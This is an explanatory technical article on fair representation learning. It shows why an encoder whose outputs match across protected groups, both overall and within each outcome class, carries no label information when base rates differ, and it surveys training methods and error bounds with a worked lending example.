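# Why representations matched across protected groups, overall and within each outcome class, lose all information about the label

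## Encoders, protected groups and base rates

Fair representation learning is a branch of machine learning that aims to rewrite each person's record so that the new version reveals nothing about a protected characteristic, such as race or sex, but still supports useful predictions. The function that rewrites the record is called an *encoder*, and its output, a list of new features, is called a *representation*. A bank, employer or hospital then makes predictions from the representation and never sees the original record.

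To keep a representation from revealing group membership, researchers usually require it to have the same distribution in every group. Some methods apply this requirement to each group as a whole. Others apply it separately among people who share an outcome, for instance among those who repaid a loan and again among those who did not. When a yes/no outcome is more common in one group than in the other, a representation that meets both conditions exactly is statistically independent of the outcome, so a predictor built only on it can do no better than guessing.

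### Who holds the data

McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2017), in *Provably Fair Representations*, describe a lending example with three parties: a credit bureau that prepares the data, a bank that decides who gets a loan, and a government authority that oversees fair use of the data. The bureau passes every record through the encoder and gives the bank only the encoded data. The bureau also computes fairness guarantees for the authority, which can then judge the data release without inspecting each model the bank later builds.

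The bank may have any motive. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes an indifferent user of the data, who cares about accuracy but not fairness, from an adversarial user, who wants to discriminate. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) adds a user who wants fair decisions with reasonable accuracy. It makes sense to plan for the adversarial user, because a representation that prevents deliberate discrimination also prevents accidental discrimination.

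Deleting the group column rarely removes the information about group, because other columns stand in for it. McNamara and colleagues cite redlining, where lenders used an applicant's neighbourhood as a proxy for race or class. Features that are only weakly related to the group can also reveal it in combination. In *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* (2023), Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan give the example of visits to pinterest.com, which had a small correlation with being female in the United States. One such feature is nearly useless for guessing a person's sex, but a long browsing history contains many of them, and together they support a much better guess. So the encoder has to remove the group information from the features in combination, which is much harder than dropping a column.

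X is a person's original record, Φ is the encoder, and Z = Φ(X) is the representation. G is the person's group, either a or b. Y is the outcome, 1 for a positive and 0 for a negative. In the lending example, Y = 1 means that the person repays, but in other applications the positive outcome is the bad one, such as default or reoffending, which often confuses people comparing papers. A *downstream predictor* is any rule h that receives Z and returns a decision Ŷ = h(Z), so all its information about a person comes through Z. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) bases its analysis on this chain from X to Z to Ŷ.

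### The running example

The *base rate* of a group is the share of its members with a positive outcome, here repayment. If 600 of 1,000 people in group a repay and 300 of 1,000 people in group b repay, the base rates are p_a = 0.6 and p_b = 0.3. The *base-rate gap* is Δp = p_a − p_b = 0.3.

That gap is fairly large, which makes the arithmetic easier to see. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, report gaps for three datasets that researchers often use to test fairness methods. The gap is 0.199 between men and women in Adult (whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars), 0.132 between Black and white defendants in COMPAS (whether a defendant reoffends within two years), and 0.086 between white and non-white respondents in Californian census income data. Gaps arise for many reasons. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic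 Fairness?*, mention income, which differs by age and sex, and breast cancer, which affects very few men. Δp describes recorded outcomes, which may reflect past injustice, but the mathematics is the same whether or not they do.

### Independence, overall and within an outcome class

Two quantities are *independent* when learning one does not change the probabilities of the other. Z is independent of G, written Z ⊥ G, when every value of Z is equally common in both groups, which we call *overall matching*. Z is *conditionally independent* of G given Y, written Z ⊥ G | Y, when the same holds among the positives and among the negatives separately, which we call *within-class matching*.

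Suppose an encoder reduces each person to a single value Z, either 1 or 0. Here are two such encoders, Φ₁ and Φ₂, applied to the 2,000 people.

| | People | Z = 1 under Φ₁ | Z = 1 under Φ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group a, repay | 600 | 390 (65%) | 480 (80%) |
| Group a, do not repay | 400 | 60 (15%) | 80 (20%) |
| **Group a, all** | **1,000** | **450 (45%)** | **560 (56%)** |
| Group b, repay | 300 | 240 (80%) | 240 (80%) |
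| Group b, do not repay | 700 | 210 (30%) | 140 (20%) |
| **Group b, all** | **1,000** | **450 (45%)** | **380 (38%)** |

Representations can match across groups overall without matching within each outcome class, and vice versa. Φ₁ matches overall because it marks 45% of each group, but it marks 65% of the repayers in group a and 80% of those in group b. Φ₂ matches within each class because it marks 80% of repayers and 20% of non-repayers in both groups, but it marks 56% of one group and 38% of the other.

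The totals in the table follow from the rows above them by the *law of total probability*. A group's overall distribution is an average of its distributions among positives and among negatives, with the base rate as the weight:

$$P(Z=z\mid G=g)=p_g\,P(Z=z\mid Y=1,G=g)+(1-p_g)\,P(Z=z\mid Y=0,G=g).$$

For Φ₂ this gives 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56 in group a and 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38 in group b. Both sums use the same class percentages, so the difference of 0.18 comes entirely from the weights. The proof that both conditions together remove the label depends on this identity.

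### Rates and criteria for a decision

Now let the bank use the mark in the crudest way and lend to exactly the people with Z = 1. Three rates describe its decisions in each group:

- The *selection rate* is the share of the group that receives a loan.
- The *true-positive rate* is the share of repayers who receive a loan.
- The *false-positive rate* is the share of non-repayers who receive a loan.

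A decision satisfies *demographic parity* when the selection rate is the same in both groups, and *equalized odds* when the true-positive and false-positive rates are each the same in both groups. With Φ₁, the bank lends to 45% of each group, so demographic parity holds. Equalized odds fails, because the true-positive rates are 0.65 and 0.80 and the false-positive rates are 0.15 and 0.30. With Φ₂, equalized odds holds, since both groups have a true-positive rate of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.2, but demographic parity fails because the selection rates differ.

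The criteria also differ in the data they need. Checking demographic parity requires only decisions and group memberships, while checking equalized odds requires a record of who would have repaid. According to Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, this is why many legal and professional frameworks rely on demographic parity (which they call statistical parity).

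### Why researchers constrain the representation

A bank that trains one fair loan model has shown nothing about its next model. A condition on Z covers all of them at once, and the argument takes three lines. Let S be the set of values of Z for which a given predictor approves the loan. Under overall matching,

$$\begin{aligned}P(\hat Y=1\mid G=a)&=P(Z\in S\mid G=a)\\&=P(Z\in S\mid G=b)\\&=P(\hat Y=1\mid G=b).\end{aligned}$$

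The first and third equalities hold because the predictor approves a person exactly when Z falls in S. The second is the overall matching condition. The selection rates are therefore equal, so the predictor satisfies demographic parity. Conditioning every term on Y = 1, and then on Y = 0, proves in the same way that within-class matching gives equalized odds. Parikh and colleagues prove both versions for risk scores as well as for yes/no decisions. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan note in *Classification* that the overall version follows from the data processing inequality, the information theory result that processing a signal cannot add information to it.

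The argument holds for any set S, whether the bank chose it with an excellent model, a poor one, or a deliberate attempt to exclude group b. The converse also holds. If every yes/no rule on Z selects both groups equally often, then the two distributions of Z assign the same probability to every set, which is overall matching. Requiring demographic parity from *all* downstream predictors is therefore equivalent to requiring overall matching, and requiring equalized odds from all of them is equivalent to requiring within-class matching.

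The guarantee requires the bank to decide from Z alone. If the bank also uses each applicant's group or its own records, approval no longer depends only on whether Z falls in S, and the first line fails. Group-specific approval thresholds break the guarantee for the same reason.

Testing a few predictors is a weak substitute for matching the distributions. McNamara and colleagues object that earlier methods often relied on a particular learner failing to be unfair, and that a user who cares only about accuracy may even have an incentive to pick a weak learner that makes the representation look fair. Bounding the distance between the groups' distributions avoids this problem. Madras and colleagues show that the difference between the groups' selection rates under any predictor on Z is at most the *total variation distance* between their representations, which is the largest difference between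 the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. If the representations nearly match, every predictor on Z therefore comes close to demographic parity.

### From 2013 to 2026

Modern work on fair representations starts with *Learning Fair Representations*, in which Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013) sought a representation that would "lose any information" identifying members of the protected group while keeping as much else as possible. Their encoder assigns each person probabilistically to one of a set of prototypes, and a training penalty pushes the two groups towards equal shares of every prototype. They imagined an impartial party building the representation and a vendor classifying people from it, and they argued that the result could turn "any classification algorithm into a fair classifier". They based this claim on demographic parity, so it covered only overall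 matching.

Hardt, Price and Srebro introduced equalized odds in 2016. In the same year a public dispute broke out over COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants in US courts for their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants had been labelled high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the developer, answered that a given score meant the same chance of reoffending in both groups. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan then started the modern series of impossibility results by proving that the two sides' criteria cannot both hold when base rates differ, unless the score predicts perfectly.

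Researchers then built encoders to meet these criteria. Madras and colleagues trained theirs against an adversary, a second network that guesses the group from the representation Z. They showed that also giving the adversary the outcome Y changes the target from demographic parity to equalized odds. By 2018, methods existed for matching representations both overall and within each outcome class.

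Zhao and Gordon proved that demographic parity alone forces the two groups' error rates to add up to at least the base-rate gap, which is 0.3 in the running example. Equalized odds does not impose this bound and, according to *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019), does not rule out a perfect classifier. Lechner and colleagues showed that no fixed representation can guarantee fairness across different tasks, because demographic parity depends on who applies and equalized odds depends on which outcome is being predicted. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) proves that a fair representation cannot remove group information without harming performance when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data.

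The central result was already known for single scores by 2018. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan prove in *Classification* that a score cannot satisfy both independence and separation (their names for the conditions behind demographic parity and equalized odds) if the outcome is yes/no, the base rates differ between groups and the score carries any information about the outcome. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, a 2018 catalogue of fairness definitions, attributes the result to them.

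Bargh and colleagues reached the same conclusion for yes/no classifiers in January 2026, using the example of a hypothetical bank. The bank has 6,000 mortgage applications from experienced workers, of whom 2,000 would repay on time, and 2,000 from young workers, of whom 200 would. It preselects 1,800 of the experienced workers and 600 of the young workers. Among the experienced workers, it picks 600 of the 2,000 repayers and 1,200 of the 4,000 others. Among the young workers, it picks 60 of the 200 repayers and 540 of the 1,800 others. All of these rates are 0.3, so the bank satisfies both demographic parity and equalized odds, but it could have got the same rates by picking 30% of the applications at random.

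In May 2026 Matsui Smola and Smola stated the result for representations, as a theorem on the impossibility of fair feature learning. They note that the step is short, since the proof is the one for scores with the representation Z in place of the score. The consequence is larger, because a bank can replace a useless score by training another, but no model it trains on a representation independent of Y can learn anything about Y.

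## Matching the whole distribution across groups

Overall matching holds when every set S of values of Z has the same probability in both groups:

$$P(Z\in S\mid G=a)=P(Z\in S\mid G=b)\quad\text{for every set }S.$$

The definition uses sets of values because a continuous feature takes any exact value with probability zero. Equivalently, the total variation distance between the two groups' representations is zero, and even the best classifier cannot guess a person's group from Z better than chance. In information theory, the condition is I(Z;G) = 0, where I is *mutual information*, the average number of bits by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other.

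Z can reveal a person's group even if its average, or the distribution of each feature taken separately, is the same in both groups. Suppose Z consists of two features, each 0 or 1. In group a they always agree (half the members have two 1s, half have two 0s), and in group b they always disagree. Each feature equals 1 for half of each group, but comparing the two features reveals everyone's group.

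### Deleting or changing the group column

Overall matching requires the encoder's output Z to have the same distribution in each group. Deleting the group column doesn't guarantee this, because it only restricts the encoder's input. Suppose the other columns reveal exactly who will repay, and an encoder sets Z = 1 for those people. It never reads the group column, but it sets Z = 1 for 600 people in group a and 300 in group b, so the distribution of Z differs between the groups.

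A common test of finished models is to change only the group entry in a person's record and check whether the output changes. The same encoder passes because its output never changes. So a model can ignore the group entry and still produce very different distributions in the two groups.

An encoder can also fail that test and match overall. For example, Φ₃ marks 450 people in each group. In group a they are 450 of the 600 repayers, and in group b they are all 300 repayers and 150 of the 700 non-repayers. If Φ₃ picks those 150 at random, changing a non-repayer's group entry from a to b can turn Z from 0 to 1. Φ₃ gets equal totals by treating the groups differently, which may be a legal problem. *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (Zhao, 2021) notes that the law often prohibits using sensitive data directly in an algorithm, and cites the EU's General Data Protection Regulation.

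Overall matching is therefore only one of several kinds of invariance to group, some of which Parikh and colleagues compared in 2026.

### Prediction loss plus a weighted penalty

Almost every training method for overall matching minimises an objective of the same form:

$$\min_{\Phi,h}\;E\big[\ell(h(Z),Y)\big]+\lambda\,D(Z,G),\qquad Z=\Phi(X).$$

The first term is the loss of a predictor h that predicts Y from Z. D measures how strongly Z depends on the group, and the weight λ sets how heavily that dependence is penalized. With λ = 0 this is ordinary training. Minimizing D alone would be useless, because an encoder that gives everyone the same Z has D = 0. Many methods add a third term, the error in reconstructing X from Z, so that Z stays useful for tasks other than predicting Y. The methods differ mainly in how they compute D.

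Zemel and colleagues compute it from their prototypes, which are k points v₁, …, v_k in the same space as the records. The probability of assigning record x to prototype k falls with the distance d between them:

$$m_k(x)=\frac{e^{-d(x,v_k)}}{\sum_j e^{-d(x,v_j)}}.$$

The penalty is the sum, over all prototypes, of the absolute difference between the groups' averages of m_k. The survey *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (2021) gives the full objective as a weighted sum of reconstruction, parity and prediction losses. Training moves the prototypes until this weighted sum stops falling.

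Equal averages are equivalent to overall matching if the bank sees only the index of a prototype drawn with these probabilities, but not if it sees the probabilities themselves. Suppose there are two prototypes, everyone in group a has probabilities (0.5, 0.5), half of group b has (1, 0), and the other half has (0, 1). The averages are equal, but a bank that lends to people whose first probability exceeds 0.9 lends to half of group b and nobody in group a.

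### Training against an adversary

Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, replaced the fixed penalty with an adversary, whose output A(Z) is its estimate of the probability that a person belongs to group a. Their penalty is

$$D=E\big[\mathbf 1\{G=a\}\log A(Z)+\mathbf 1\{G=b\}\log(1-A(Z))\big],$$

which is close to zero when the adversary guesses well and strongly negative when it guesses badly. Training repeats these steps:

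1. Take a small random batch of people and encode them.
2. Compute the prediction loss, the reconstruction error and D.
3. On one batch, adjust the adversary to raise D. On the next, adjust the encoder, the predictor and the reconstruction network to lower the weighted sum of all three terms.

The best possible adversary outputs the true probability P(G = a | Z). Its average log-loss is the uncertainty about G that remains after seeing Z, so D, the negative of this loss, equals I(Z;G) − H(G). Here I(Z;G) is the mutual information between Z and the group, and the *entropy* H(G) is the uncertainty about G before seeing Z. The encoder does not affect H(G), so an encoder that lowers D against this adversary also lowers I(Z;G).

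Real adversaries are imperfect, so they always underestimate the leak. According to *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022), an encoder trained against a weak adversary may still leave bias that a strong one can uncover. Too strong an adversary is also a problem, because it gives the encoder weak gradients, the signals for how to adjust it. Edwards and Storkey tried freezing the adversary when its accuracy passed 90% and freezing the encoder when that accuracy fell below 60%, which sometimes helped.

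Zhou, Ip and Huang (2025), in *Fair Sufficient Representation Learning*, also object that maximising an adversary's error need not remove the group information. With two groups, if the adversary is wrong about everyone, reversing its guesses gives every person's group. The encoder should instead aim to keep the adversary at chance level.

A regulator could also use the adversary's error rate to estimate the largest possible selection gap. McNamara and colleagues prove a tight upper bound on the selection gap of any decision made from Z. If β is the lowest *balanced error rate* (the average of the two groups' error rates) that anyone can achieve when guessing the group from Z, no selection gap exceeds 1 − 2β. The encoder Φ₂ marks 56% of group a and 38% of group b, so the best guess is "a" when Z = 1 and "b" when Z = 0. This guess is wrong for 44% of group a and 38% of group b, so β = 0.41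 and the bound is 0.18, exactly the gap between 56% and 38%. A trained adversary's error rate may be higher than β, though, so using it in the formula can understate the worst possible gap.

Edwards and Storkey compared their method with the prototype method on the Adult dataset and on hospital data, where the task was to predict readmission. They ran each method 100 times with different settings on each of five random splits of the data. Their method had the better balance of accuracy and selection gap in most cases.

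### Penalties computed from pairs of people

Other methods compare people's representations directly instead of using an adversary. *The Variational Fair Autoencoder* (Louizos, Swersky and colleagues, 2015) starts from a variational autoencoder, in which an encoder network turns each record into a probability distribution over Z and a decoder network rebuilds the record from a draw of Z. The decoder also receives the person's group, so Z does not have to encode it. If group and outcome correlate, an encoder trained without the outcome could produce a random or degenerate representation, so the method also uses the label in training. But that correlation also lets group information back into Z, since features that help predict repayment will be more common in the group that repays more often.

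They therefore added a penalty on the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), a distance between two distributions. Let z₁, … be the representations of n_a people from group a and z′₁, … those of n_b people from group b. The estimate is

$$\frac{1}{n_a^2}\sum_{i,j}k(z_i,z_j)+\frac{1}{n_b^2}\sum_{i,j}k(z'_i,z'_j)-\frac{2}{n_an_b}\sum_{i,j}k(z_i,z'_j).$$

The function k measures how similar two representations are. Louizos and colleagues use the Gaussian kernel k(z, z′) = exp(−γ‖z − z′‖²), which is 1 for identical representations and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The estimate is the average similarity within group a, plus the average within group b, minus twice the average between the groups. With this kernel and unlimited data, the estimate is zero only when the two distributions are equal.

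For a representation with the values 0 and 1, the estimate is 2(1 − e^(−γ)) times the squared difference between the groups' shares of Z = 1. With γ = 1, it is 1.264 × 0.18² ≈ 0.041 for Φ₂ and zero for Φ₁, which sets Z = 1 for 45% of each group. The number of pairs grows with the square of the batch size, so Louizos and colleagues approximate the estimate with 500 random features during training. With more than two groups, they compare each group with everyone pooled together.

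Zhou and colleagues use *distance covariance*, which tests whether people who differ in group also tend to lie further apart in Z than chance would predict. Code the group as 0 or 1, and let (Z′, G′) and (Z″, G″) belong to two other people drawn at random. Then

$$V(Z,G)=E\big[\|Z-Z'\||G-G'|\big]-2E\big[\|Z-Z'\||G-G''|\big]+E\|Z-Z'\|\,E|G-G'|.$$

This is zero exactly when Z and G are independent. With two groups of equal size, it equals one eighth of 2E‖Z_a − Z_b‖ − E‖Z_a − Z_a′‖ − E‖Z_b − Z_b′‖, where the subscripts give the group of each person drawn. So it has the same structure as MMD, but uses distances instead of similarities.

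Their encoder minimises −αV(Z,Y) + (1−α)V(Z,G), plus a small term that keeps Z close to a standard Gaussian distribution. The first term rewards dependence on the label and replaces the prediction loss. They then freeze the encoder and train a predictor on its output. In simulations with 10,000 training examples, changing α barely affected the error rate or the selection gap when the outcome and the group depended on different features. When the outcome and the group shared features, giving fairness more weight reduced the gap but raised the error.

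In *Deep Fair Learning*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) add a distance-covariance penalty to an ordinary prediction loss and train the encoder and predictor together. Their method needs group labels only during training, which avoids some of the legal difficulty with Φ₃. They describe versions for overall and within-class matching, but their reported experiments use the within-class version, so they don't test overall matching.

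Shi and colleagues also show that when a new predictor uses a nearly matched representation, its average scores for the two groups differ by at most M√V / (2π_aπ_b), where V is the distance covariance, π_a and π_b are the groups' shares of the population, and M measures the predictor's complexity. The bound weakens as M grows, because a very sensitive predictor can exploit tiny differences. For example, suppose Z is a number with six decimals whose last digit is even for everyone in group a and odd for everyone in group b. The MMD and the distance covariance could both be close to zero, but a predictor that uses the last digit would separate the groups perfectly. Total variation distance, which covers every predictor, would be 1. A small penalty at the end of training therefore doesn't guarantee that every predictor will score the groups similarly.

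### The error that equal selection rates force

Suppose an encoder matches the groups overall. Every predictor on Z then selects the same share s of each group, and Zhao and Gordon use this to prove that the groups' error rates add up to at least the base-rate gap. Let e_a and e_b be the error rates. In either group g, the base rate and the selection rate can differ only if some decisions are wrong:

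$$|p_g-s|=\big|E[Y-\hat Y\mid G=g]\big|\le E\big[|Y-\hat Y|\mid G=g\big]=e_g.$$

The equality holds because p_g and s are the averages of Y and Ŷ in the group, and the inequality because positive and negative differences can cancel in an average but not in an average of absolute values. The triangle inequality then gives

$$|\Delta p|=|p_a-p_b|\le|p_a-s|+|s-p_b|\le e_a+e_b.$$

In the running example, if the bank lends to 450 people in each group, at least 150 of the 600 repayers in group a go without a loan. In group b, only 300 people would repay, so at least 150 loans go to non-repayers. Φ₃ makes only these 150 mistakes in each group, so each error rate is 0.15 and their sum is 0.30, which equals the base-rate gap. Φ₁ also selects 45% of each group, but it makes 270 mistakes in each, so its error rates sum to 0.54.

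The bank could reach the same minimum with any selection rate s between 0.3 and 0.6, as long as it ranks people correctly within each group. The error rates are then 0.6 − s in group a and s − 0.3 in group b. They always add up to 0.3, and s determines how that total is split between the groups. At s = 0.6, group a has no errors and group b has an error rate of 0.3. At least one group must have an error rate of 0.15 or more, and only s = 0.45 keeps both at 0.15.

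If 90% of applicants came from group a, a bank that cared only about overall accuracy would choose s = 0.6. Its overall error would be 0.03, but all of it would fall on group b. Zhao and Gordon warn about this, which is why their bound adds the two groups' error rates without weighting them by size.

A classifier may have to make some decisions at random to reach the bound. If the records show only whether a person will repay, the 600 repayers in group a look identical, so the bank can select 450 of them only by lottery, approving each with probability 0.75. In the 2022 journal version of their paper, Zhao and Gordon construct a randomised classifier that attains the bound, assuming access to the best unconstrained classifiers. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024) extends the idea to encoders, constructing representations that guarantee demographic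 parity without losing accuracy relative to the best classifier that satisfies it. It also mentions the drawback that the same person can get different decisions on different days.

When matching is only approximate, the selection rates s_a and s_b may differ, which adds a middle term to the triangle inequality:

$$e_a+e_b\;\ge\;|\Delta p|-|s_a-s_b|\;\ge\;|\Delta p|-d_{TV}(Z_a,Z_b),$$

where d_TV(Z_a, Z_b) is the total variation distance between the groups' representations. A perfect predictor has a selection gap equal to the base-rate gap, so the bound on its errors is zero, as it should be. Zhao and Gordon also prove versions for the Jensen–Shannon and Hellinger distances. With equal group sizes, the squared Jensen–Shannon distance is the mutual information I(Z;G), the quantity that an ideal adversary measures, so this version suits adversarial training. It is much weaker, however. At exact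 matching in the running example it guarantees an error sum of only 0.033, compared with 0.30.

Zhao extends the result to outcomes that are amounts instead of yes/no labels. If predictions have the same distribution in both groups, the groups' mean absolute errors add up to at least the difference between their average outcomes. For example, if people in one group repay 9,000 dollars on average and people in the other repay 7,000, the two mean absolute errors must add up to at least 2,000 dollars.

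### Zhao and Gordon's experiment on Adult

In 2019 Zhao and Gordon tested this on the Adult dataset, with 30,162 training and 15,060 test records. The base rates for earning more than 50,000 dollars were 0.310 for men and 0.113 for women, a gap of 0.197 (slightly below the 0.199 that Matsui Smola and Smola report). They trained a network with three hidden layers to predict income, attached an adversary to its last hidden layer, and varied the weight on the adversary's loss. In the table below, the bound in the last column is 0.197 minus the selection gap.

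| Adversary weight | Overall error | Sum of group errors | Selection gap | Lower bound on the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.157 | 0.275 | 0.189 | 0.008 |
| 0.1 | 0.159 | 0.278 | 0.190 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0.162 | 0.286 | 0.113 | 0.084 |
| 5 | 0.166 | 0.295 | 0.032 | 0.165 |
| 50 | 0.201 | 0.360 | 0.028 | 0.169 |

A weight of 5 removed about five sixths of the selection gap and raised the overall error by less than one percentage point. Raising the weight from 5 to 50 reduced the gap by only another 0.004 and added 3.5 points to the overall error. Most of this increase in error probably comes from the difficulty of training against a heavily weighted adversary, since the bound barely changes between the two settings.

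The measured sums are consistent with the bound but far above it, by 0.13 to 0.27. Even without an adversary, the errors add up to 0.275, more than the 0.197 that the theorem requires at exact parity. The theorem therefore allows for the network to reach exact parity on Adult without making more mistakes. One reason for the slack is that the columns of Adult do not determine a person's income, so the network makes many mistakes unrelated to fairness. A predictor can reach the bound only if it makes no mistakes beyond those that parity forces. The experiment shows that accuracy fell as the selection gap closed, but it is a weak test of the inequality.

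Zhao and Gordon also report the difference between the two groups' error rates, so each group's error rate can be calculated from the sum and the difference. With no adversary, it was about 0.195 for men and 0.080 for women. At the highest adversary weight, 50, it was about 0.236 for men and 0.124 for women. Predicting a low income for every woman would have given an error rate of 0.113, lower than the network's rate for women at that weight.

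The difference between the groups' error rates hardly changed, staying between 0.106 and 0.116. Zhao and Gordon proved that matched representations make the groups' error rates similar when labels are nearly noise-free and the best decision rule is nearly the same in both groups. They attribute the small effect here to noise and differing decision rules. They also measured selection gaps only for the one predictor they trained, and a different predictor on the same features might have had a larger gap.

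### How much label information survives

Accuracy depends on the particular predictor and threshold, while mutual information measures what Z reveals about Y to any predictor. By the chain rule for mutual information, what Z reveals about Y and G together can be split in two ways:

$$I(Z;Y)+I(Z;G\mid Y)=I(Z;G)+I(Z;Y\mid G).$$

Exact overall matching means I(Z;G) = 0, so

$$I(Z;Y)=I(Z;Y\mid G)-I(Z;G\mid Y).$$

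The first term on the right is the information Z gives about repayment to someone who already knows the group. It cannot exceed H(Y|G), the uncertainty about repayment that remains once the group is known. The second term measures how far Z is from within-class matching. In the running example, H(Y) is 0.993 bits and H(Y|G) is 0.926 bits, so under overall matching Z can contain at most about 0.93 of the 0.99 bits of information about the label.

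Φ₃ keeps much less than that. Of the 900 people it marks, 750 repay, and of the other 1,100, 150 repay. Knowing Z reduces the uncertainty about repayment from 0.993 to 0.609 bits, so I(Z;Y) is 0.384 bits. Computing the two terms of the identity separately also gives 0.487 − 0.103 = 0.384.

The cap of 0.93 bits is not attainable in this example. Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, prove that under exact overall matching the most label information that Z can carry is

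$$\max I(Z;Y)=H(Y)-|\Delta p|\,H(G),$$

assuming that X determines both Y and G. With groups of equal size H(G) is 1 bit, so the maximum here is 0.993 − 0.3 = 0.693 bits. An encoder with three values, Φ₄, reaches it:

| | Z = 2 | Z = 1 | Z = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group a | 300 repayers | 300 repayers | 400 non-repayers |
| Group b | 300 repayers | 300 non-repayers | 400 non-repayers |

Each value of Z is as common in one group as in the other, so the overall distributions match. A bank that sees Z = 2 or Z = 0 knows the outcome, and for the 30% of people with Z = 1, the two outcomes are equally likely. The remaining uncertainty about the outcome therefore averages 0.3 bits per person.

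For equal group sizes, no encoder does better. Among people with a given value of Z, let d be the repayment rate in group a minus the rate in group b. Because Z has the same distribution in both groups, d averages 0.3 over that distribution. Where d is positive, the pooled repayment rate lies between d/2 and 1 − d/2, which leaves at least d bits of uncertainty about repayment. Where d is zero or negative, the uncertainty is still at least d because it cannot be negative. The average uncertainty is therefore at least 0.3 bits.

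Zhao and colleagues also solve the reverse problem. An encoder that keeps all the label information must reveal at least I(Y;G) about the group, which is only 0.067 bits here. Randomly choosing between two encoders for each person, and recording the choice in Z, can give any weighted average of their results. Choosing Φ₄ or the plain label with equal probability would give 0.84 bits about repayment and 0.033 bits about the group. Allowing a little leakage therefore recovers a lot of label information. This calculation covers only overall matching, and relaxing both conditions at once requires a separate bound.

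Overall matching by itself reduces accuracy whenever base rates differ, but it removes all information about the label only in extreme cases, such as when everyone in one group repays and nobody in the other does. Φ₄ keeps so much of that information because Z = 1 means a repayer in group a and a non-repayer in group b. Overall matching allows this because it compares only the groups' overall distributions of Z.

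## Matching within each outcome class

Within-class matching compares only people who share an outcome. It holds when every set S of values of Z has the same probability in both groups among the positives, and again among the negatives:

$$P(Z\in S\mid Y=y,G=a)=P(Z\in S\mid Y=y,G=b)\quad\text{for }y=0,1\text{ and every set }S.$$

This rules out Φ₄, which sets Z = 1 for 300 of the 600 repayers in group a but for no repayers in group b.

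Zamani, Özgür and Skoglund (2025), in *An Information Geometric Approach to Fairness with Equalized Odds Constraint*, write the condition as I(Z;G|Y) = 0. Someone who already knows a person's outcome then learns nothing more about the group from Z. Z can still carry information about the group through the outcome, but at most as much as the outcome itself carries, which is I(Y;G) = 0.067 bits in the running example.

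Φ₁ and Φ₂ show that neither kind of matching implies the other. The simplest example of within-class matching without overall matching is a perfect predictor, Z = Y. In both groups, every repayer has Z = 1 and every non-repayer has Z = 0, so the representation matches within each class whatever the base rates are. But the overall distributions differ, because Z = 1 for 60% of group a and 30% of group b. If the base rates were equal, within-class matching would imply overall matching, because each group's overall distribution would be the same weighted average of the two class distributions.

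Perfect prediction requires records that fully determine the outcome. Real records don't, and they often predict better in one group than in the other. Suppose the best available signal flags 90% of repayers and 10% of non-repayers in group a, but 80% and 20% in group b. An encoder can match the groups by flipping the signal for a randomly chosen eighth of group a, which gives group a the same rates as group b. This makes predictions worse for group a without improving them for group b. Parikh and colleagues list this effect, known as levelling down, among the risks of within-class matching.

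### The selection gap

Within-class matching leaves a gap between the groups' selection rates, and the law of total probability gives its exact size. Take any yes/no decision made from Z, with true-positive rate t and false-positive rate f. Both groups share these rates under within-class matching, so their selection rates are

$$s_a=p_a\,t+(1-p_a)\,f,\qquad s_b=p_b\,t+(1-p_b)\,f.$$

Subtracting one from the other gives

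$$s_a-s_b=(p_a-p_b)\,t-(p_a-p_b)\,f=\Delta p\,(t-f).$$

Φ₂ has t = 0.8 and f = 0.2, so its selection rates of 56% and 38% differ by 0.3 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.18. A perfect predictor has t − f = 1, so its selection gap equals the base-rate gap.

The difference t − f measures how informative the decision is about repayment. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* proves only that the selection gap cannot exceed the base-rate gap, but the identity also shows that the selection gap shrinks as the predictor gets weaker. A weaker predictor with t = 0.5 and f = 0.3 would select 42% of group a and 36% of group b, a gap of only 0.06. So a bank that keeps within-class matching can narrow its selection gap only by making its decisions less informative about repayment.

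The same averaging gives the difference between the groups' error rates. Since 1 − t is the share of repayers whom the bank turns down,

$$|e_a-e_b|=|\Delta p|\cdot|f-(1-t)|.$$

The false-positive and false-negative rates are both 0.2 with Φ₂, so each group has an error rate of 0.2. If the false-positive rate fell to 0.1, the error rates would be 0.16 in group a and 0.13 in group b.

### One penalty per outcome class

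Training methods for within-class matching use the same objective as overall matching, a prediction loss plus a weighted penalty, but compute the penalty within each outcome class. With MMD, the penalty is the sum of two terms, one comparing the groups' positives and the other comparing their negatives. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) applies this penalty to a predictor's output.

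Madras and colleagues use one adversary and give it the outcome Y along with Z. They compute its average error separately for each combination of group and outcome, and the encoder tries to lower

$$D=2-\sum_{g\in\{a,b\}}\;\sum_{y\in\{0,1\}}\mathrm{err}_{g,y}.$$

An adversary that guesses at random has an error of 0.5 in all four cells, so D = 0. One that is always right has D = 2. Because each cell counts equally, the adversary cannot score well by guessing the larger group every time.

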